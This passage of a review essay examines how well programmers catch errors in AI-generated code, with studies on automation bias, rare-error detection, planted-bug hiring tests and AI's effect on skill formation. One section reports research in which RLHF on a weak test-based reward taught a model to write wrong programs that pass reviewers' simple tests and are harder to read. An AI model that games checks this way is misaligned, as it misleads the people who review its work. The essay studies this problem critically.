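| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
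| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Nearly every participant did some extra checking, but more than half of the failures involved checks that weren't aimed at anything in particular. One participant said of the example tests and required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed-case input, tested that requirement and found the error.

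Confidence was again a poor guide to correctness. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who regularly handed whole tasks to agents caught no more defects than those who seldom did.

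The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, and many learned that a solution they had submitted confidently was broken. They didn't check more often afterwards, but when they did check, more of them recognised the defect. Practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

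A visible failure may have had a similar but much briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, a difference that hadn't appeared in their pilot.

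### Students and programs that pass simple tests

An older experiment with students shows how training can make a model's errors harder to catch. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, the developer builds an automatic score that predicts those ratings, and training pushes the model towards answers with a high score. If raters overlook certain errors, training does not push the model to avoid them.

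In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience judge whether AI-generated programs solved difficult programming problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. When they were sure of their judgment, they earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. The researchers checked the judgments against a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

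The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to build a score from them, so they based a stand-in on how students checked programs in a pilot. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This stand-in correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

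After the model's training, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it.

Training that rewards a program for passing easy tests removes the errors that easy tests catch and leaves the rest. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards one could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the version from after training passed every test the student tried, even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version.

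The programs also became harder to read, with fewer small helper functions and more tangled logic, so students had to depend even more on their tests. The later programs contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students tried at least as hard on these programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

The choice of reward is open to criticism, because a developer who had 34 tests for a problem wouldn't normally train on the two easiest. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs became more correct, and people accepted its wrong answers far less often. The result therefore applies to training on a weak measure of correctness, and a different measure might have had a smaller effect. But every set of tests has gaps, and human raters are often in a hurry. An agent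 that keeps revising its code until a project's tests pass will filter out its errors in much the same way, even without further training.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Nine of the ten students did worse after the training, but with so few people the change was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The model was small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues also counted an answer of "50% sure" as a rejection, so some of the wrong programs they recorded as caught were ones the students couldn't decide about.

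The much larger group of students in Pădurean and colleagues' classroom lab can't be compared with these ten, because the students could see a failing test and only had to find its cause.

### The results side by side

The first two rows are professionals, the next two are mixed groups and the last is students.

| Experiment | People | Task | Time per item | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
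| Naiakshina and colleagues | 76 freelance developers | Store passwords with an assistant that suggests MD5 | – | 68% of those notified | – |
| Bappy and colleagues | 14 professional engineers | Build or debug with a model, with no mention of security | Part of a session of about 45 to 60 minutes | 14% | – |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional | Judge one assertion about a function | About 2 minutes taken | 49% | 26% |
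| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | Build a function with an agent whose code passes the checks | About 6 minutes taken for misses, 11 for catches | 39% found and fixed | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | Judge a program, with the option of testing it | Limit of 10 minutes | 70% before the model's training, 52% after | – |

Only one of the five rows has a false-alarm rate. For the other four, it is impossible to tell how much of the hit rate comes from skill and how much from readiness to object. In the password experiment, for example, a developer who distrusted everything the assistant suggested would have counted as a success.

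The hit rates also measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank professionals against students. Wen and colleagues' students only had to decide whether a program was correct, and they earned more for right answers. Bappy and colleagues' engineers had to think of security unprompted while doing another task. Their lower hit rate reflects this difference in task more than any difference in ability.

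### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Automation bias is a likely reason programmers miss flaws in AI-generated code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this bias compounds a second problem. Models produce code by predicting what is likely to come next, so even their faulty code looks right. A model's mistake may not look odd to a programmer the way another person's slip often does.

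In the assertion experiment, participants missed 51% of the incorrect assertions, partly because they leaned towards acceptance. With the same sensitivity but no such leaning, they would have missed about 38%. The leaning therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the misses, and the rest come from difficulty in telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

This calculation may understate automation bias, because people who trust a machine may also read less carefully, which would lower their sensitivity. On the other hand, Kaufman and colleagues had no human-written assertions for comparison, and someone who looks for a fault and can't find one will usually accept the code, whoever wrote it. Most participants also flagged both assertions for `match_parens`, including the correct one, which is hard to reconcile with blanket trust in the model.

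The effort of finding a counterexample explains more. A reviewer can reject code after one failing case, but has to decide when to stop looking if none turns up, because passing cases can't prove the code is right. In the assertion experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, people took about the same time whether they judged rightly or wrongly.

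Dissanayake and colleagues found a larger gap, with people spending 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the assertion experiment is the cleaner comparison. In both studies, people may also have spent longer because they had already spotted something odd and had a reason to keep going.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding code, an AI assistant increased participants' workload regardless of their experience or the size of the code. The researchers attribute this to participants still having to understand the code while also managing the conversation with the assistant and comparing its answers with their own understanding. Live programming tools, which show programmers what code does as they edit it, may help. A literature review, *Human-AI Experience in Integrated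 Development Environments* (2025), cites work in which live programming made checking less demanding and reduced both over-reliance on AI code and needless rejection of it.

Reviewers can't spot some errors without specific knowledge, however long they look. A line that calls MD5 works and looks normal. The developers who kept it after a warning had apparently thought about security and reached the wrong conclusion. Dissanayake and colleagues' less skilled participants may also have struggled partly because they didn't know a library or subject well enough, since one of them admitted to understanding the expected output but not all of the code.

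Scientists who program are especially at risk of missing errors in AI-generated code. O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, who often used models for help with languages and libraries they barely knew. Their most common check was to run the code and look at the output. Most were confident that they would catch errors, but their chat logs included several cases where the code did something unintended that could have affected their results.

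Expertise seems to protect programmers to some extent. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes a small debugging experiment that used mathematical proof instead of tests to determine whether a fix was correct. Expert programmers could often tell when the model, GPT-4o mini, was giving them a false answer and ignore it, while novices were at serious risk of following it. This is closer to the results on silent defects than to those of the assertion experiment, possibly because judging a one-line assertion about a short function requires little specialist knowledge.

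Reviewers also may not know what the code was supposed to do. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 400 errors that Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had made on hard Python tasks. Someone who knew no Python could recognise more than four in five of them from a plain-English account of what the program did. Most of the others involved details such as which library function to use or what its arguments meant.

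Between 44% and 47% of the errors visible in plain English arose because the instructions left something open and the model filled the gap with a reasonable guess. For example, it might write code that returns a default value where the user wanted an error message. A reviewer can catch this only by knowing or asking what the user wanted, not by reading more carefully. Most of the experiments removed this difficulty by giving participants written requirements, so their results probably understate how often it matters at work.

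Lack of time is the weakest of the explanations, at least for these experiments. It may have affected Wen and colleagues' students, who used about nine of their ten minutes on average. But participants in the assertion and agent experiments largely set their own pace, and they spent less time on the errors they missed.

People partly choose how long they spend reviewing code, and experiments give them little reason to spend long. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort. Real work has higher stakes, but also deadlines. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software, only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The more carefully people said they read, the less often they recalled accepting code that later turned out to have a bug (a correlation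 of −0.53). Both measures are self-reported, and careless readers may also fail to notice some of the bugs they accept, which would make the true relationship stronger.

People's confidence is not a reliable sign that they have checked enough. In the assertion experiment, they were no less confident when their verdicts were wrong, and in the agent experiment, they were only slightly less confident when they missed defects. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who program and found no reliable connection between their confidence in their checking and how they had checked. That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

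Asking people how thoroughly they checked works somewhat better. Sixteen participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across items, because people who gave higher ratings overall weren't more thorough than people who gave lower ones. An interviewer could therefore learn more by asking a candidate which of several items they checked least thoroughly than by asking how sure they were of each.

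## Does a good score predict careful review at work?

In hiring research, predictive validity is the link between a test score and later job performance. Nobody seems to have measured it for a test on flawed AI-generated code. The best alternative is to compare the test with the job and work out how each difference affects the score.

| In the test | At work | Likely effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
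| Candidates know that there are errors | Nobody announces an error | Raises it |
| Errors are common, often in half the items | Most changes may be fine | Raises the hit rate, and probably the false-alarm rate too |
| The code is short | A change may span many files | Raises it |
| Somebody has written down what the code should do | Requirements may be vague or missing | Raises it, although employees know their own project better than a candidate can |
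| An interviewer is watching | Reviewers mostly work alone | Could go either way |

Most of these differences raise candidates' scores, but they probably help some people much more than others. If so, an employer can't correct for them by discounting every score by the same amount, because the ranking may be wrong too. For example, someone who reads closely only after a warning gains much more from it than someone who always reads closely, so the two can look the same on the test.

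### Knowing that there is something to find

Telling reviewers what to look for can make them much more likely to find it. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) had 150 people review code containing vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code. Many participants apparently knew enough to find the flaw but weren't thinking about security.

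*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Developers often missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect, but many more found it once the researchers told them the change contained one.

Both experiments were about security, and "look for security problems" is a more useful hint than "there are three bugs", so a general warning may help less. But nearly all interviews with planted errors give candidates some warning. Some people who pass would therefore have missed the same errors on an ordinary working day.

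Reviewers also behave differently if they know that a model wrote the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs to check and repair. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written the code from prompts the researchers had chosen because they produced errors. In a zoo management program, for example, the code that created a lion set the color of its feathers. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that Copilot had written the code and did not tell the others.

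The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also spent more time looking at the screen and rated their own effort higher. Of the 14 people in the uninformed group, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized a model had written the code.

With 28 people, the difference in bugs fixed was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Suspicion may not explain the whole difference, because participants could use Copilot for their repairs and the informed group seemed to use it more. Every program contained errors, so the experiment didn't test whether the informed group would also raise more false alarms on correct code. Both groups were also told to check and repair the code, so the experiment measured how knowing the code's origin affects people who are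 already looking for faults. A reviewer at work may not know the code's origin and may not be looking for faults.

An interviewer who tells candidates that a model wrote the code gives them an advantage. Engineers who prompted an agent themselves also know this at work, but a colleague who reviews the change may not.

### How people review agents' changes

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at real reviews of agents' work, studying 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, some from people and some from AI agents. They measured duplication in the 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. A model scored how similar in meaning each new function was to every existing one, and they kept the highest score for each pull request. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, so agents were more likely to rewrite code they could have reused.

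Duplicated code works, but it causes trouble later, when somebody fixes a bug in one copy and doesn't know about the other. Reviewers might be expected to object. Yet across the full set of projects, their comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful than their comments on people's, and less often angry or disgusted. (They were also more often sad.)

Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. That is possible, but they didn't measure it. They counted neither approvals nor missed errors, and they used an automatic classifier trained on everyday English to identify reviewers' emotions. Reviewers may simply have less reason to get angry with a program than with a colleague who ought to know better. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* goes beyond this evidence in telling engineers that reviewers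 "actually feel better about approving" agents' code.

Records of what reviewers did are more useful here than records of their tone. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison within the same projects, in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. The typical pull request of either kind had no comments on specific lines. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

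These findings come from different data, but they would be consistent if reviewers ignored many of the agents' changes and argued at length over the rest. If so, some errors get through at work because nobody reviewed the change. The test doesn't measure whether engineers would review a change at all, because candidates have to judge every item. Their scores show only how well they review code once they have decided to review it.

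### When errors are rare

In the mid-2000s, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began testing how well people find targets that rarely appear. Participants searched pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and said whether it was present. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

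Professionals also do worse when the things they are looking for are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

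The effect applies to each kind of target separately. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer might therefore stay alert to a kind of bug they see often and still miss one that turns up once a year.

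*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rarer had no reliable effect on sensitivity (d′), but it shifted response bias (c) towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, which suggests that the average is somewhat too high.

A change in bias alone can greatly lower the hit rate. Suppose the rarity of errors at work raised c from 0.33 to 1.0 for Kaufman and colleagues' participants and left d′ unchanged. They would catch 24% of the incorrect assertions instead of 49%, and their false alarms would fall from 26% to 10%. The size of that shift is invented, but it shows that a test with an even mix of correct and incorrect items can measure sensitivity fairly even when the hit rate on the job is much lower.

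Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when targets are rare, or press the "absent" key out of habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to inattention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for either rare or common targets. Candidates' minds probably wander less during an hour-long interview that decides whether they get a job than during an afternoon of routine approvals.

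### Has anyone tested rarity in code review?

A good score apparently does not predict careful review at work. An experiment to test this would be easy to design. One group of programmers would review ten flawed changes mixed with ten correct ones, and another would review the same ten flawed changes mixed with 190 correct ones. But at two minutes per change, each person in the second group would need more than six and a half hours, and realistic changes take far longer to review, which may be why nobody has run the experiment.

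The results from visual search may not apply to code review. Someone looking for a letter or a weapon takes a few seconds and answers yes or no. A reviewer follows the logic of the code, often for many minutes, and can write comments or run a test instead of giving a verdict.

Feedback is another difference. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards "absent" was larger when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. Constant confirmation that nothing was there seems to teach people to expect nothing. Reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, since nothing happens when they approve a correct change and a flawed one may not cause problems for months.

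In some tasks without feedback, the effect reverses. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and one category gradually became rare. When nobody told them whether they were right, they began to include items in the rare category that they would earlier have left out. The category "flawed" is easy to broaden in this way. A reviewer who rarely sees a real bug might start treating clumsy names and unusual layouts as faults, which would mean more false alarms instead of more misses.

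There is some indirect evidence from programming. In the agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people seemed to catch more hidden defects straight after a visible failure than after a correct task. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a defect. Seeing thousands of harmless changes could explain this, but so could fatigue or a habit of giving the most difficult changes to the busiest reviewers.

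### Longer code and unwritten requirements

A short item also doesn't show how attention fades. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change with two bugs in different files. One group got a mishandled corner case first and a missing `break` statement last, and the other group got them in the reverse order. When the corner case came first, 61% of people found it, compared with 36% when it came last. For the missing `break`, the figures were 52% and 43%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants tended not to think the order had influenced them.

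A test made of one-page items can't show who would still be reading carefully by the last file of a long change. In the Chromium OS reviews, reviewers also missed security defects more often when a change touched more directories. An interviewer could test for sustained care with fairly little effort by putting one of the errors near the end of a longer change and rotating its position between candidates. Without the rotation, the interviewer couldn't tell whether candidates missed an error because it was hard to spot or because of where it appeared.

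Written requirements make the test easier in one way, because candidates don't have to find out what the code is for. But candidates lack the knowledge of a project that employees pick up over months. In the comparison cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, most of the interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions or background. A candidate who has just opened the code can't point out that it duplicates a function in another folder, so the test may underrate someone who would become a good reviewer after settling in.

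The test may also focus on a small part of what reviewers contribute. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects people catch in code review make software harder to maintain or extend but don't affect what it does now. Tests with planted errors deal almost entirely with the other 25%, partly because errors in behavior are easier to put in an answer key. That could still be the right choice for a team that worries about a model's bugs, but the score doesn't measure reviewing in general.

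### Being watched

Live interviews add an observer, who can make candidates perform worse, as in the live-coding experiments that Romaniuk cites. But in one visual search experiment, filming people improved their detection of targets overall, though it didn't reduce the effect of rarity.

These results may differ because an audience helps with tasks that mainly need effort and hurts with those that need hard thinking, but none of the experiments involved judging code. For an employer, the variation between people matters more than the average effect. Some candidates will check more thoroughly when watched than they would alone, while others will freeze and miss a bug they would otherwise have found. Letting candidates do the review alone and discuss it afterwards would reduce both problems, but it would also make it easier for them to get unauthorized help.

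### Planting errors in live work

Airports have dealt with rare threats by making them less rare. Under a system called threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how it works:

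1. The system picks a prerecorded image of a threat and merges it with the image on the screen.
2. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, as with any other bag.
3. The system then tells the screener about the fake and records whether they caught it.
4. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before going back to work.

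This addresses several of the differences in the table. The screener is doing real work and doesn't know when a fake threat will appear among a great many harmless bags. The practice also gives the employer an ongoing measure of job performance, which is what a hiring test is supposed to predict.

The results are encouraging but limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. Performance data from American airports are secret, so outside researchers can't check much of this. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fakes, but this figure is given without a false-alarm rate, and a screener could raise it by searching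 more bags by hand.

The fakes also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic, either because the object's position in the bag was impossible or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to recognize the fakes, their hit rate is a poor measure of how well they find real weapons, and the same is true for engineers and planted bugs.

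Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In some blocks, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that all contained a T into the 250 ordinary ones, and told participants after each extra display whether they had missed it. Participants then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very low. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays, with little sign of a benefit for a target that never appeared in them.

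If that holds for code, planting off-by-one errors would make reviewers better at noticing such errors but might not help them notice a check that the program never runs. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the team's model makes, and somebody would have to update them as the model changed.

Other experiments give further reasons for caution. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. A software team could have a second reviewer check risky changes, which takes more time but requires no deception.

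Measuring reviewers with planted errors would take a long time. A reviewer who handled 20 changes a week, one of them planted, would see about 50 planted errors in a year. If they caught 40, their true hit rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. That range is much narrower than a three-bug interview can give, but still too wide to rank colleagues who perform similarly. Planting errors would also change how people review, since reviewers who expect one every week have a reason to stay alert that reviewers elsewhere don't have.

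### The Linux kernel dispute

Planting flaws to test reviewers can go badly without permission, as a well-known case shows. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented names to send a few deliberately flawed patches, or proposed changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to know whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, and they said they told the maintainers about each flaw before anyone could add it to the kernel.

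The maintainers had not agreed to take part. The university's ethics board had exempted the study because it did not regard the work as research on people, although the study tested whether the maintainers would notice a flaw.

The dispute broke out in April 2021, when a member of the same research group sent more patches that maintainers considered worthless. The group said the patches came from a new analysis tool and belonged to a separate project, but by then the maintainers had no reason to believe this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, stopped accepting contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones until someone had rechecked them. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper from a leading security conference.

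The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published its review that May. None of the deliberately flawed patches had entered the kernel, but volunteers had reread more than 400 earlier contributions from the university. Most were fine, and a few dozen contained what appeared to be honest mistakes. So a study with a handful of patches created a great deal of work for the maintainers and put years of good-faith contributions under suspicion.

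An employer can plant errors more easily because it can ask its reviewers first. Airport screeners know the machine inserts fake threats, but not when, and the system still works. A software team could agree to a similar arrangement, with rules about who sees the results and whether they affect anyone's pay. Reviewers who think the exercise is meant to catch them out may start to distrust their colleagues' changes as well as the model's.

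Planted errors are harder to remove safely from code than from X-ray images. A fake gun exists only on the screen, so there is nothing to take out of the bag, but a flawed change is real code. In the Linux study, the only safeguard was the researchers' promise to point out the flaw in time. A company could do better by creating the flawed version in a separate copy of the codebase and having the review software block it whatever the reviewer decides. A colleague might still copy the code before anyone reveals the error, so somebody has to record every planted change and check that none has spread.

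### What hiring research supports

No published study links a score on one of these tests to performance on the job. The closest evidence is i0exception's unmeasured impression that people who did well in the Pocus screen also did well after joining. More broadly, *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) found little research on whether any of the newer alternatives to the standard technical interview work.

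Psychologists have studied hiring tests in other occupations for about a century, and two kinds are relevant here. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job, and a bug hunt is roughly this kind of test. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the answers are scored by rules set in advance.

In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that work samples have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their estimates were 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. A 1998 analysis that textbooks relied on for years had given higher figures, 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues argued that such figures were too high because earlier researchers had often adjusted too much for a problem in the data. Employers can observe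 performance only among the people they hire, who tend to have similar scores, and this makes a test look less useful than it is.

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a candidate who scores in the top half on the test has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for someone chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.42, the chance is 64%.

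A bug hunt probably falls short of even 0.33. That figure is an average over many jobs, mostly from carefully developed tests, and a screen with three bugs is a very small sample of the work. Sackett and colleagues' figures also concern overall job performance, which is broader than catching a model's mistakes. A test might predict overall performance reasonably well, because capable engineers tend to be good at many things, without predicting who will catch those mistakes during routine work.

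The research gives better guidance on how to run the test. Romaniuk cites reviews that found structure made interviews more reliable and easier to compare, and recommends that interviewers practice by independently scoring the same sample performances. For a test on flawed code, that means giving every candidate the same items, deciding beforehand what counts as an error, and having two people mark the answers separately. The evidence for structure also favors a fixed set of flawed code over interviews in which the model supplies the errors.

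The ideal way for an employer to find out whether scores predict careful review would be to test all candidates, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the new engineers' code reviews a year later. Few companies would agree to ignore the results of a test they had paid for. An employer could more easily test its current engineers and compare their scores with their recent code reviews, although they have less reason to try hard than applicants do.

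The main obstacle to either version is measuring careful review. Missed errors go unnoticed until they cause trouble, and many never do. Counting the bugs that later surface in approved changes would penalize people who review the riskiest code, while counting comments would reward fussiness. Planting errors in live work, with the team's consent, would be fairer because the employer would know which planted errors each reviewer missed.

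The numbers would also have to be larger than most companies can manage. Suppose that the skill behind the test and careful review at work have a true correlation of 0.7, but that the test has a reliability of 0.4 and the measure of reviewing a reliability of 0.5. Random error in both would shrink the correlation that the employer sees to about 0.31:

0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

A study needs about 80 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. A large technology company could find them within a single department. A startup that hires five engineers a year would need sixteen years and would have to use the same test throughout.

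## Does using AI weaken the skill, and does practice on flawed code build it?

Even a test that predicted careful review would measure an engineer's ability only on the day they took it. Many engineers who pass will then work with a model that writes most of the code. If that weakens their ability to find errors, their scores will become outdated. Employers can train reviewers as well as select them if practice on flawed code strengthens this ability.

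People who use AI may lose the skill, or they may never acquire it because the model does the work they would have learned from. Nearly all the evidence from programming is about people who are still learning.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

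Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin focused on debugging, code reading and concepts because they consider these most important for overseeing AI-generated code, and left out code writing. One debugging question showed a program that incorrectly opened a Trio "nursery", the block in which several tasks run side by side.

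Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between those averages. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person with it about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

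The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, and the typical participant without it ran into three. Some of those errors were typing slips, but others taught people how Trio works. For example, these two lines look nearly the same:

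```
trio.sleep(1)
await trio.sleep(1)
```

The second line pauses for one second. The first doesn't pause, because Python runs a function of this kind only when the program waits for it with `await`. Python prints a warning about the missing `await`, which a person never sees if their assistant wrote the line correctly. Someone who has had to work out what the warning means is more likely to notice the same mistake in a model's code.

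The group without AI did better on the quiz, even though four of its 26 members didn't finish the second task and everyone in the AI group finished it.

### What the better learners did

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
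| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the code writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and they were faster than everyone except those who had it write everything. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. Retyping the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

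The people who relied on the assistant to find their mistakes scored lowest. That fits the explanation about errors, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were already struggling had more reason to keep asking for help, which could also explain the low scores. The groups are also tiny, with the 86% coming from two people.

The main result has limits too. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The session took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. The quiz came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure what either group remembered a month later, and it covered only the library they had just used. Learning less about Trio doesn't make someone worse at reviewing code in general, though they would be a poor choice to review a model's Trio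 code.

### Agents, and what students remember

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents demand even less of the person using them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 54 computer science students who had to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

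The students with the agent produced better first versions in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which they answered without looking at it. They were worse at recognising functions and snippets from their code and at saying what a piece of it was for. They weren't clearly worse at predicting how the page would behave if a given line changed, which is arguably the task most like code review.

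Next, both groups had to add features with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is shaky, since the agent affected how good the first version was.

Balepur and colleagues also found that background knowledge of web programming predicted how well students in both groups understood their code, but predicted the quality of the first version only in the chatbot group. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so an employer couldn't have told the two apart from the finished page alone.

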